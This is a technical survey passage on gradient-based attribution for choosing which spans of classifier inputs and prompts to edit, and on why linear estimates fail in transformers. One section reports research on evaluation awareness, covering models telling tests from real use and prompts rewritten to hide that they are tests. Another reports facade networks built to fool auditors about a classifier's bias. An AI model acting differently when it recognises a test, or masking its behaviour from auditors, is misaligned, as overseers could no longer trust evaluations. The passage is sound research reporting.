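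The extra candidates needed 23,100 forward passes per round, compared with 5,500 for GreaTer, but this difference is small next to the 225,000 passes both methods then used for validation. With that much testing, a badly chosen span mostly wastes computation, because the search can keep the original wording.

The edits were small, and the average prompt stayed about the same length. One edit produced the phrase "query inquery sentence", despite the penalty for unnatural text. The edits also depended on the model. When Chakma and colleagues tested prompts refined for one model on the other, only three of eight did better than the unrefined versions.

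## Rewriting the selected spans in classifier inputs and prompts

After a program selects spans, an editor writes the new text, and a search usually tries many versions and keeps the best one. If the edit works, the reason may be the choice of spans, the editor or the search. Few published experiments cleanly isolate the effect of the selection, which requires keeping the editor and the search fixed and changing only which spans the program marks, for example by marking random ones.

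### MiCE: gradient masks, a trained editor and a search

MiCE, Ross and colleagues' method for changing a classifier's label with a small edit, is a good case to start with because the experiments vary several of its parts separately. The models it uses are now old. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, and the editor was T5, a language model originally trained in part to fill gaps in text.

MiCE first trains its editor, a T5 model. It takes texts from the classifier's training data, computes the gradient of the label's logit for each one, and masks the tokens whose gradients have the largest L1 norms. The masked share varies at random between 20% and 55%. T5 receives the masked text with the label in front and learns to restore the missing words. This teaches it which words tend to go with each label.

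The second stage makes the edit. MiCE again masks the tokens with the largest norms, but now writes the desired label in front, and T5 fills the gaps to suit it. A binary search between 0% and 55% looks for the smallest masked share that works. For the dentist's 200-token email, with "personal" as the desired label, the search would go roughly like this:

1. Mask 27.5% of the tokens, which is 55, and have T5 write 15 versions.
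2. If the filter classifies any of them as personal, try half that share, about 28 tokens. If not, try about 83.
3. Halve the remaining range twice more, writing 15 versions each time.

This saves time if masking more tokens makes the label easier to change, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If no version changes the label, a beam search keeps the three texts with the highest probability of the desired label and edits each again, for up to three rounds in total.

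Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews (IMDB), newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and multiple-choice reading questions (RACE). The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE obtained the desired label. The size of an edit is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original text.

| Version | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: edit size | Newsgroups: flip rate | Newsgroups: edit size | RACE: flip rate | RACE: edit size |
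|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.915 | 0.331 |
| Random masks | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.968 | 0.378 | 0.799 | 0.440 |
| Editor without the first stage | 0.995 | 0.360 | 0.941 | 0.418 | – | – |

The first two rows may not isolate the effect of how the places to edit are selected. Ross and colleagues describe the random version as a change to the first stage, where the masks serve to train the editor. If the second stage still used gradients, both versions chose where to edit in the same way, and the smaller edits came from a better-trained editor. The comparison would then be weaker evidence that the norm finds good places to edit than it appears.

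Labels affected edit size more than the choice of mask did. With gradient masks but no labels during training or editing, the average edit on IMDB was 0.369, more than twice the size of the edits with labels at both stages. Labels at only one stage helped much less (0.362 with labels only during editing, 0.327 with labels only during training). An editor trained on random masks with labels needed smaller edits than one trained on gradient masks without them.

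The search explains most of the high flip rates. Even the untrained editor changed 99.5% of the IMDB labels, which Ross and colleagues attribute to the many candidates that the second stage generates. A full run of three rounds generates 420 versions and requires 420 forward passes through the classifier but only seven backward passes.

MiCE tests so many candidates that using a gradient to choose the spans saves relatively little computation. It runs seven backward passes, one for each text whose tokens it ranks. For reviews of about 230 tokens, measuring the actual effect of masking each ten-token phrase would take about 24 forward passes per text, or 168 in all. That is well under half the passes MiCE already uses to test candidates, and generating those candidates takes further work. The gradient saves much more compared with measuring every token separately, which would take about 1,600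 passes.

On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE's edits were about as small as theirs, with an average size of 0.179 compared with 0.149. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people changed. The people were trying to reverse the review's meaning, while MiCE's edits only had to change the classifier's output, which can happen without reversing the meaning. In one glowing review, changing the closing score from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the classifier label it negative.

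Ross and colleagues examined the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. When the desired label was negative, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the words that MiCE removed more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score more than the prose. Attribution is most useful to an editor in cases like this, because someone reading a review for its meaning could easily leave the score unchanged.

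### What later editors kept

More recent methods mostly replace the trained infilling model with a general-purpose language model. They include the important words in its prompt and ask it to rewrite the text with a small change that would alter the label.

*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes the important words from a BERT classifier. It compares gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP; the last two score words by running the model on many altered copies of the text. An earlier method, FIZLE, prompts the language model to name the important words itself. When Wang and colleagues ran FIZLE with Llama3-8B on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, 64.5% of its lists included words that weren't in the story. Attribution scores avoid this error because they can only rank words that are in the text.

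FitCF also shows the language model examples of successful edits. It makes these examples automatically, using the important words, and discards any that fail to change BERT's label. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. These are the percentages of AG News stories whose label changed when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the edits:

| Version | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP |
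|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten examples | 77.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Examples made without important words | 41.5 | 37.5 | 40.7 | 37.0 |
| Five examples instead of ten | 13.5 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| No check that the examples work | 34.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 34.0 |

Halving the number of examples hurt performance far more than omitting the important words did. With three of the four attribution methods, including those words improved performance by two to five percentage points.

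The gradient column is an exception, with a higher flip rate, but its edits were also much larger. Word changes averaged 99% of the story's length, compared with about 34% for the other three methods. When the prompt left out the important words, the average fell to 36% and most of the flip-rate advantage disappeared. The words chosen by gradient seem to have led the language model to rewrite nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of selecting spans.

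FitCF uses BERT to find the important words, but its flip rate counts changes in the label that the large language model itself gives the text. A word can matter a lot to BERT and very little to Qwen, so these results can't show whether attribution helps to change the prediction of the model used to compute the gradient.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) avoids this problem by using the same BERT classifier for the attributions and the test. A language model writes an edit and the classifier checks it. If the label stays the same, the language model tries again with feedback, up to five times. The feedback can be a list of important words, the classifier's confidence, or the language model's own written criticism.

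This experiment includes a control that most others lack. With OLMo2-7B as the editor, Wang and colleagues compared lists of the highest-scoring words with lists of the lowest-scoring words and of random words. The table gives the flip rates for gradient × input. In SNLI, a classifier judges whether a premise sentence supports a hypothesis sentence, and the editor changes one of the two.

| Feedback | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
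|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| Lowest gradient × input | 0.968 | 0.758 | 0.593 | 0.760 |
| Highest gradient × input | 0.976 | 0.773 | 0.624 | 0.782 |

Naming the highest-scoring words worked better than naming the lowest-scoring ones in all four columns, so the scores carry some information. But random words did better than the highest-scoring ones on AG News and on SNLI premises, and had a slightly higher average over the four columns (0.800 against 0.789). On SNLI premises, naming any words, whatever their scores, produced most of the gain over no feedback. A list of words may simply push the editor to try something different from its last attempt.

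Selection did help keep the edits small. Wang and colleagues report that, across all the attribution methods, naming the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the flip rate by only 1.09% but reduced the amount of editing by 11.02%. Smaller edits matter to the dentist's office, which wants to change as little of its email as possible.

The effect on flip rates was weak, probably in part because the language model didn't follow the list closely. Wang and colleagues observe that it often rephrased whole sentences. In MiCE, T5 could write only in the gaps, so a poor selection does more harm there and a good one should help more. An office that wants the same control over where changes fall could have a newer model return only the replacement phrases, then insert them with ordinary software.

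Retries mattered more than the choice of words here too. On SNLI premises, fewer than 30% of first attempts changed the label, but with up to five retries and no feedback, the label changed for about half of the texts.

Some recent work skips the selection step. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a baseline prompt that has a language model classify a review and then make the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. In the example, a "dull, predictable" movie becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) prompts GPT-4o in a similar way to create training data, with "I love this movie" becoming "I dislike this movie".

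Letting a language model choose the edits without attribution scores makes sense when the label depends on the ordinary meaning of the text, because a capable model can already identify the words that express an opinion. It is riskier when the classifier relies on unexpected features. A model that rewrites film reviews by their meaning might never change the score at the end, even if the classifier depends on it, and the dentist's filter may rely on something equally unexpected. An experiment could plant a meaningless token that decides the label, as Bastings and colleagues did, and check whether editors find it sooner with attribution scores than without them. The iFlip and FitCF comparisons use ordinary reviews, news and sentence pairs, for which the language model's general knowledge is already mostly sufficient.

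### GMPO: scoring and rewriting a prompt

Unlike an edit to a single classifier input, an edit to a language model's instructions has to work for many different questions, so it succeeds if it improves average performance. Methods for editing prompts include GradPO, which grows spans around gradient peaks, and GMPO (Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization), in which Zhao and colleagues combine first-order masking estimates with a large language model as the editor.

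In each of ten rounds, GMPO picks the three training examples that the current prompt handles worst. It joins the instructions, the question and the correct answer into one text and computes the loss on the answer alone. It then uses one backward pass to predict how much masking each 16-token window before the answer would change that loss. GMPO lists the windows with the largest predicted changes in either direction and passes the list to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes three new versions of the instructions for each example. GMPO measures the loss of three smaller open judge models on the training examples with each new version, puts the losses on a common scale, and keeps the version with the lowest average.

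Two details weaken the connection between the scores and the edits. If the model has no mask token, the reference is the embedding of a padding or end-of-text token, which has its own problems. The windows also cover the example question, which the editor can't change, so the list may include places where no edit is possible.

Zhao and colleagues are also unclear about what the editor should do with the list. They say in one place that GMPO rewrites the most influential segments, but in another that the scores help the editor preserve important content while improving the weaker parts. Their prompt for the editor fits the second description, since in it they call the listed windows critical for performance and tell the editor to preserve what is truly critical.

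That instruction doesn't suit a ranking by absolute value. Because the target score is a loss, windows worth keeping have positive effects and harmful ones have negative effects. Suppose the window "show each step of the calculation" has an effect of +0.4 and the window "answer in a single word" has an effect of −0.5. The second would rank higher, and the editor would read that it is critical, although its negative effect suggests removing it. The list includes the signed scores, but the prompt doesn't explain what the sign means.

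The editor can also replace the whole prompt rather than edit only a few influential windows. For example, for a task that asks whether an expression such as "not True or False" is true, the final prompt is a six-step procedure that gives the order of operations and the effect of each operator.

Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting prompts with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two sets of maths problems and five groups of reasoning tasks. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with parts of the method removed:

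| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full GMPO | 84.22 |
| One judge instead of three | 83.61 |
| No attribution | 82.95 |
| Random choice among the new prompts | 81.33 |

A standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning scored 79.33. GMPO without attribution scored 3.6 points higher, and attribution added another 1.3. Letting the judges choose among the candidates contributed 2.9 points, more than twice as much as attribution.

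The 1.3 points measure how much the list of windows adds to the pipeline, not how accurate the scores are. A list of random windows might also have helped by drawing the editor's attention to particular passages, as random words did in iFlip. Zhao and colleagues call the scores a "heuristic proxy" for importance.

GMPO's prompts also worked on gpt-4.1-nano, a model that had no part in making them. They averaged 86.30, compared with 81.70 for the step-by-step prompt and 83.56 for TextGrad, which uses a language model's written criticism in place of numerical gradients. GradPO's prompts mostly failed the same kind of test. GMPO's result suggests that much of the improvement came from generally clearer instructions, which a strong editor can write without knowing which tokens a particular model responds to.

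### Rewriting prompts that look like tests

Language models can sometimes tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from a real user. This ability, called evaluation awareness, worries safety testers because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used attribution to look for the wording that identifies a prompt as a test, then had a language model rewrite test prompts to sound like real requests.

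Another language model wrote the 300 starting prompts, some in the style of a test and some in the style of a real request. In one pair, the realistic version is written as if from the developer of a travel diary who needs the city from a user's post about landing in Kyoto. The test version asks the model to process a record that mentions the city of "Exampleville". Other test prompts had lettered answer options.

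Singh and Chaudhary placed each prompt inside a question that asks the model to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Their target was a contrastive score, the logit for "Evaluation" minus the logit for "Deployment". They attributed this score to the prompt's tokens and ignored those of the surrounding question.

The study used integrated gradients with a zero reference and 50 steps, which takes 50 forward and backward passes for each prompt, or 15,000 for the whole set on each model. It didn't compare the results with gradient × input, so it doesn't show whether a single backward pass would have found the same wording.

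The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, the larger of the two models they analysed this way. Selecting a few spans should work better when the attribution is more concentrated, although editing the tokens with the most attribution doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Singh and Chaudhary then combined the scores from all the prompts, dropped tokens that occurred fewer than three times, and collected the strongest tokens in each direction into a dictionary of "promoters", which favour the answer "Evaluation", and "inhibitors", which favour "Deployment". To edit a new prompt, their program looks up dictionary entries on a similar subject. Unlike ordinary span selection, it doesn't compute which spans of that prompt matter, and a phrase that matters in only one prompt may not be in the dictionary.

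According to the method description, the editor replaces promoters with inhibitors. But the published instructions give the editor only inhibitor phrases, as "inspiration scenarios". They also require it to replace artificial names with realistic ones, remove the language of testing, and keep all code and data unchanged. As a result, the editor rewrites the entire prompt. In one example, a request to "perform sentiment analysis" on a record flagged by "Agent_001" becomes a message from Alex in customer success, who wants someone to check the label on a restaurant review.

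Singh and Chaudhary combined this editing with steering, which here means subtracting a vector associated with evaluation from the model's internal states in four layers. They tested both on 200 prompts that the models confidently took for tests, and counted how often the answer changed to "Deployment":

| Model | Editing only (%) | Steering only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5 | 23.5 | 69.5 |
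| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0 | 41.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5 | 17.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 15.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5 | 39.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0 | 25.5 | 63.0 |
| Average | 48.2 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

Editing alone changed almost half of the answers, but it is unknown how much the attribution contributed. The instructions already list several of the most obvious signs of a test, and any competent language model could remove those without a dictionary. Measuring the attribution's contribution would require a run with the same editor and instructions but with either no dictionary phrases or phrases taken at random from the realistic prompts.

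The differences between models are weak evidence that the dictionary captures wording to which the Phi-3 models are particularly sensitive. The dictionary came from the two Phi-3 models, and editing changed 53.8% of their answers on average, against 45.5% for the other four models. But Gemma 3 4B, which contributed nothing to the dictionary, had a higher rate than Phi-3 Medium, and some models' answers may be easier to change regardless of where the dictionary came from.

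The flip rate also depends entirely on a model's answer when asked whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary didn't measure whether the models then handled the underlying task differently, even though that difference is the reason to hide a test. Rewriting can also change the test itself, because their instructions let the editor drop a multiple-choice format. A question without its answer options is usually harder, so scores before and after the edit may not be comparable.

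## Why the linear estimate goes wrong

The first-order estimate goes wrong when the slope of the target score changes between the original text and the masked text. In transformers, the slope changes for several common reasons, which lead to different mistakes in choosing what to edit.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose the dentist's email advertises free whitening in two places, and the filter's score depends on them through

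$$F = 1 - e^{-(u+v)},$$

where $u$ and $v$ measure how strongly each phrase suggests a free offer. Both are 3 in the original email, and masking a phrase sets its value to 0. The original score is 0.998, almost the maximum of 1, and its slope with respect to either value is only $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the distance of 3 gives the estimate for one phrase.

| Masked | Estimated drop | Real drop |
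|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Both phrases | 0.015 | 0.998 |

The estimate for one phrase is about six times too small because of saturation, meaning that the curve gets steeper as $u$ falls. The estimate for both phrases is 67 times too small because they are also redundant. Either one alone keeps the score at 0.95, so each looks unimportant.

Suppose "act now" adds a fixed 0.03 to the score. The estimate ranks it above both offers, so an office willing to change two phrases would mask "act now" and one offer. The score would then be 0.95, whereas masking both offers would have cut it to 0.03.

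Leave-one-out would rank the offers first here, since masking either one lowers the score by 0.047. But if "act now" added 0.06, leave-one-out would be wrong in the same way as the gradient. It corrects for saturation in a single phrase but doesn't measure the effect of masking two phrases together.

### Attention weights that barely move

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which calculates attention separately. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vector at every position it can read. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. A word can therefore affect the output through its value, which carries content, or through its key and query, which help determine how much weight each position gets.

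If a position has attention weight $s$, the slope of that weight with respect to the position's own attention score is $s(1-s)$. This is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99 or 0.01. If a head reads two positions and gives the first a weight of 0.99, the first position's score is 4.6 higher than the second's. If an edit makes the first score 4.6 lower than the second instead, the weight falls by 0.98, but the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.09.

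The estimate can also be far too large. If the weights start out equal, the same change of 9.2 in the attention score gives an estimated change of 2.3 in the weight, which can't change by more than 0.5.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that saturated attention weights cause large errors in practice. They studied attribution patching, which uses the same first-order estimate to predict the effect of replacing a model's internal activations with their values from a second prompt. In one test, Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, had to name the country that Barcelona is in, and the second prompt asked about Beijing. The researchers actually replaced each activation, ranked the activations by the measured effects, and compared this ranking with the estimated one.

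Many activations with large real effects ranked much too low, especially keys and queries, many of which could change an attention weight substantially. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, corrected most of the misses, which is good evidence that saturation was the main cause. Kramár and colleagues didn't count how often the estimate ranked an activation too high, because they planned to check the top-ranked activations by actually replacing them anyway.

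An editor is most likely to overlook words that direct the model's attention to other words. Liang and colleagues describe a passage that names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them is the answer. If a head already attends to Shakespeare's name with a weight near 1, the gradient can still pass through the name's value, but very little passes through the attention scores. The editor may then see that the name matters but miss the phrase that led the model to it.

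Redundant words can remove the slope even when no weight is near 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope of an output logit $z$ with respect to the attention score $a_j$ at position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight of position $k$ and $g_k$ is the slope of the logit with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero, and so is the slope.

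In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the attention score of either of the first two moves weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both moves the weight to the third position, so the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers, where stopping either one alone wouldn't save the prisoner.

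Masking a word changes its value as well as its key. In the same example, suppose masking a word sets its value to 0 and stops the head from reading it. The gradient through the value gives an estimated drop of 0.5 for each of the first two words. Masking only one of them has no effect, because the head switches to the other. Masking both lowers the output by 1, which is the sum of the two estimates. So redundancy can make the estimate for a single word too large, the opposite of the error with the two offers.

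### Paths that cancel

A phrase can raise the target score through one path in the model and lower it through another, so an error in the estimate for one path can change the sign of the total. Suppose masking a phrase changes the score by −5 through the first path and +4 through the second, for a total of −1. If the linear estimate is right about the first path but 30% too large for the second, it gives a total of +0.2. Someone trying to lower the score would then leave the phrase unmasked, although masking it would help.

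Kramár and colleagues describe a second cause of misses, separate from saturation. A component's direct effect on the output can cancel out its indirect effects through later layers. To disrupt this cancellation, they recomputed the estimates with each layer's contribution to the gradient set to zero in turn. Three neurons that had ranked far too low then ranked much higher.

For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so the indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. An error in the indirect part of less than a quarter for the first neuron, or less than a tenth for the second, could therefore reduce the estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its case, though two indirect effects could have cancelled each other.

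Three neurons are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The problem also depended on the particular pair of prompts, and correcting for it helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs. A developer editing instructions used with thousands of messages should therefore have less trouble with it than someone editing one email.

### Normalisation and multiplication

Transformers repeatedly normalise their internal vectors. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 uses a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Doubling a vector before either operation leaves the result the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

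An operation like this has zero gradient × input, which may explain the poor results for that score on BERT. This is one case of a more general rule. If $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ for every positive number $c$, then

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot x = k f(x).$$

For a linear function, $k = 1$ and gradient × input equals the output. For normalisation, $k = 0$ and gradient × input is zero, whatever the output. For a product of two quantities that both grow in proportion to the input, $k = 2$ and gradient × input is twice the output. Edin and colleagues give the example of comparing a query with a key. If an input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but gradient × input gives an estimated drop of 360.

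Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analyse what this does to gradient × input. They want the scores of all the inputs to add up to the model's output, a property called conservation, and they check whether each part of a transformer preserves the total. For LayerNorm, the total over the inputs is only

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

of the total over the outputs, where $\varepsilon$ is the tiny constant. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains.

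Individual scores can be large even when their sum is small, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose two phrases add perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4 to the vector at a later position. The model rescales that vector to length 1, and the target score is its component in the first phrase's direction, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Contribution removed | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
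| First phrase | −0.38 | −0.6 |
| Second phrase | +0.38 | +0.4 |
| Both | 0 | −0.6 |

The estimates for single phrases have the right signs, and the second is nearly right. But someone using the estimates to decide whether to mask a passage that contains both phrases would conclude that masking it would have no effect. The score rises when the second phrase is removed because normalisation then scales up the rest of the vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* lists this rescaling among the ways a model compensates for the removal of an attention head.

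In a whole transformer, the residual connections make this loss only partial. The mask embedding is also a better reference than zero here, because moving towards it usually changes the vector's direction as well as its length. But normalisation still curves the straight path between the original embedding and the mask embedding.

Ali and colleagues found that attention heads also break conservation, because their weights depend on the same embeddings they average. Under a simplifying assumption, the attribution totals before and after a head differ by a term that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the embeddings, so some heads can get too much credit and others too little.

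In their experiments, the sum of the gradient × input scores was often far from the model's output. For a transformer that classified images of handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. To see how much each cause mattered, the researchers treated the attention weights, the scaling factor in LayerNorm, or both as constants when computing the gradient. They then hid every word in a text, revealed the words in order of importance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. These are the results for three of the text datasets, where higher is better:

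| Scores | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Normalisation seems to distort the estimate more than attention does. Holding its scaling factor constant improved the results on all seven text datasets, each time by more than holding the attention weights constant. But ordinary gradient × input was already much better than a random order. An attribution can fail badly at conservation and still rank many words usefully. An editor who masks one phrase at a time doesn't need the scores to add up to the output, and leave-one-out effects usually don't add up to it either.

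### The distance to another token

Replacing a word can move its embedding a long way. Two embeddings with the same length and unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times the length of either. Replacing a word with an unrelated one would then move the embedding farther than setting it to zero would. Trained embeddings aren't random, and related words can be much closer together, but even replacing a word with a synonym moves the embedding by more than an infinitesimal step.

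The points between the original embedding and the reference correspond to no text. Training on ordinary text adjusts the model's outputs only at the embeddings of real tokens, so the slope at a token depends partly on how the network happens to behave at nearby points that training did not cover. Ferrando and colleagues mention a related problem called shattering, in which the gradient varies erratically between nearby points. The slope at the original embedding may then be very different from the average slope on the way to the reference.

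The size of the change also matters. Kramár and colleagues expect attribution patching to work better for small components, such as neurons, than for whole layers, though they didn't test this. Masking a word replaces the whole vector at its position before the first layer, which changes everything the model computes from that vector, so input edits are probably among the harder cases for a linear estimate.

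The most harmful error is a reversed sign. This happens when the remainder, the part of the effect that the linear estimate omits, is larger than the estimate and has the opposite sign. Let $f(\alpha)$ again be the target score at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the reference. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the real effect is

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0).$$

The estimate then has the wrong sign if the score reverses direction less than halfway to the mask. In the earlier example, where the estimate was −0.05 and the real effect was +0.05, the score reversed direction a quarter of the way there.

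Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the ratio of these two terms to detect unreliable estimates:

$$\frac{|f''(0)|}{2\,|f'(0)|}.$$

When the ratio is near or above 1, curvature can make the real change very different in size from the estimate, or opposite in sign. A high ratio alone doesn't mean that the estimate has the wrong sign. For masking one of the two free offers, the ratio is 1.5, but both terms are negative, so the real drop is larger than the estimated one.

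The same thing happened with an attention head in GPT-2 that helps to detect repeated names. The ratio for this head was 1.32. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its real effect ranked 7th. A researcher who examined only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

Over a long enough distance, the curvature at the starting point also becomes a poor predictor of the change. In one test with Pythia-410M, a smaller model, adding the second-order term raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%.

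The estimate for a span is especially likely to have the wrong sign when its token estimates cancel, because the total is small but its error may not be. The estimate for masking both "superb" and "dull" in the film review was −0.10. If each token estimate is too low by 0.06, the real effect is positive.

Zhang and Wang disagree with Kramár and colleagues about where the curvature comes from. They argue that most of it arises in the rest of the network, and that earlier work looked only at the component itself. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. This is convincing for neurons, but the softmax that Kramár and colleagues recalculated comes after the keys and queries, so it is already part of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang also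 left the recalculation method out of their comparison. The dispute matters less for text editing, because the entire model comes after the token embeddings.

### Models built to mislead

These errors can all occur in an ordinary model, but someone who controls the model can also make its gradients misleading on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical company that wants to hide a classifier's bias from an auditor with access to the weights.

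Their method adds a second, smaller network, called a facade. They train it to give every label about the same score for any text, while its gradients are largest at words they have chosen, such as the first word or common words like "the" and "of". They then add its outputs to those of the real classifier. Adding about the same amount to every label's score barely affects the predictions, but the facade's steep slopes dominate the combined gradient, much like the tiny, rapid ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret described. To make the facade harder to notice, Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer into one model the size of the standard BERT-large model.

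The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs. In the film reviews, the first word had the highest absolute gradient × input score 8.3% of the time in the original model and 99.5% in the combined one. The method worked less well on questions about a passage, where that share rose from 0.5% to 49.0%.

The false gradients also made edits less effective. HotFlip could change the original classifier's label with a single replacement in 31.7% of the film reviews. With the facade that highlights the first word, the search typically replaced that word first without changing the label, and about the same share of reviews needed two replacements.

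The researchers also trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data that encouraged it to rely on gender. They then hid this bias by adding the facade from the film-review experiment, without training a new one. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" had 15% more attribution than the average token before the change and 56% less after it, so an auditor looking for words to neutralise would probably have passed over them.

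The trick mostly failed on integrated gradients, because a ripple that rises and falls along the path adds little to the average slope. With that method, the first word of a film review ranked highest 2.2% of the time before the change and 2.8% afterwards. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

These experiments used BERT and an LSTM, and Lerma and Lucas later produced misleading gradients in an image classifier. As with the ripple, an auditor could avoid being misled by the facade by masking the pronouns and measuring the change in the predicted probabilities.

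## How well the estimates agree with real masking and deletion

To find out how often a linear estimate is wrong, researchers usually remove parts of a text, rerun the model, and compare the measured effects with the estimated ones. In these tests, signed estimates have sometimes come close to the effects of real masking, but gradient norms have mostly been poor at finding text whose removal matters.

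### What counts as agreement

Rank correlation compares the full ranking of spans by estimated effect with the full ranking by real effect. Spearman's version is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap is the share of the k spans ranked highest by the estimate that are also among the k with the largest real effects. The top-k drop is how much the target score falls when the k spans ranked highest by the estimate are removed together.

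These measures can disagree about which estimate is better. Suppose that masking six phrases in the dentist's email, A to F, lowers the "spam" score by 2.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and that these effects simply add up. Three estimates put the phrases in different orders:

| Estimated order | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Drop after masking the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D, E, F | 0.94 | 1 of 2 | 2.3 |
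| C, B, A, D, E, F | 0.77 | 1 of 2 | 1.3 |
| A, B, F, E, D, C | 0.43 | 2 of 2 | 3.0 |

The third estimate has the lowest rank correlation but leads to the best edit, because it misranks only phrases that hardly matter. Most tokens in a real text have small effects, so rank correlation mainly measures how well an estimate orders tokens that nobody would edit. Overlap avoids this problem but gives every miss the same weight. The first two estimates have the same overlap, although missing A is twice as bad for the office as missing B.

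The top-k drop is the most useful measure for choosing spans, with k set to the number of spans the editor plans to change. It needs to be compared with the drop from random spans of the same size and the drop from the spans with the largest leave-one-out effects. It is calculated by removing the spans together, so an estimate that picks two redundant phrases scores worse.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses both the top-k drop and a broader measure called the linear datamodeling score. To calculate this score, they remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and find the rank correlation between these sums and the probability of the model's original response. This tests whether the scores predict the effects of removing arbitrary combinations of sentences. But each test removes about half the sentences, while an office that rewrites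 three of the 20 phrases in an email leaves 85% of them unchanged. A gradient computed on the full text should predict the effects of small edits better than those of large ones, so a low datamodeling score is weaker evidence against using it for small edits than a low top-k drop.

### Signed estimates of masking

Ismail and colleagues compared estimated and real masking effects in their protein model by using each to choose where to edit. They took 50 proteins and tried to raise and lower each of 14 properties, such as how strongly the protein's amino acids tend to repel water. Each time, they masked 5% of the amino acids and had the model fill the gaps to suit a new value of the property. The table gives the average change in the desired direction:

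| How they chose the positions to mask | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real effect of masking each position | 0.0459 |
| First-order estimate, mask as reference | 0.0435 |
| Gradient × input | 0.0313 |
| At random | 0.0218 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 0.0187 |

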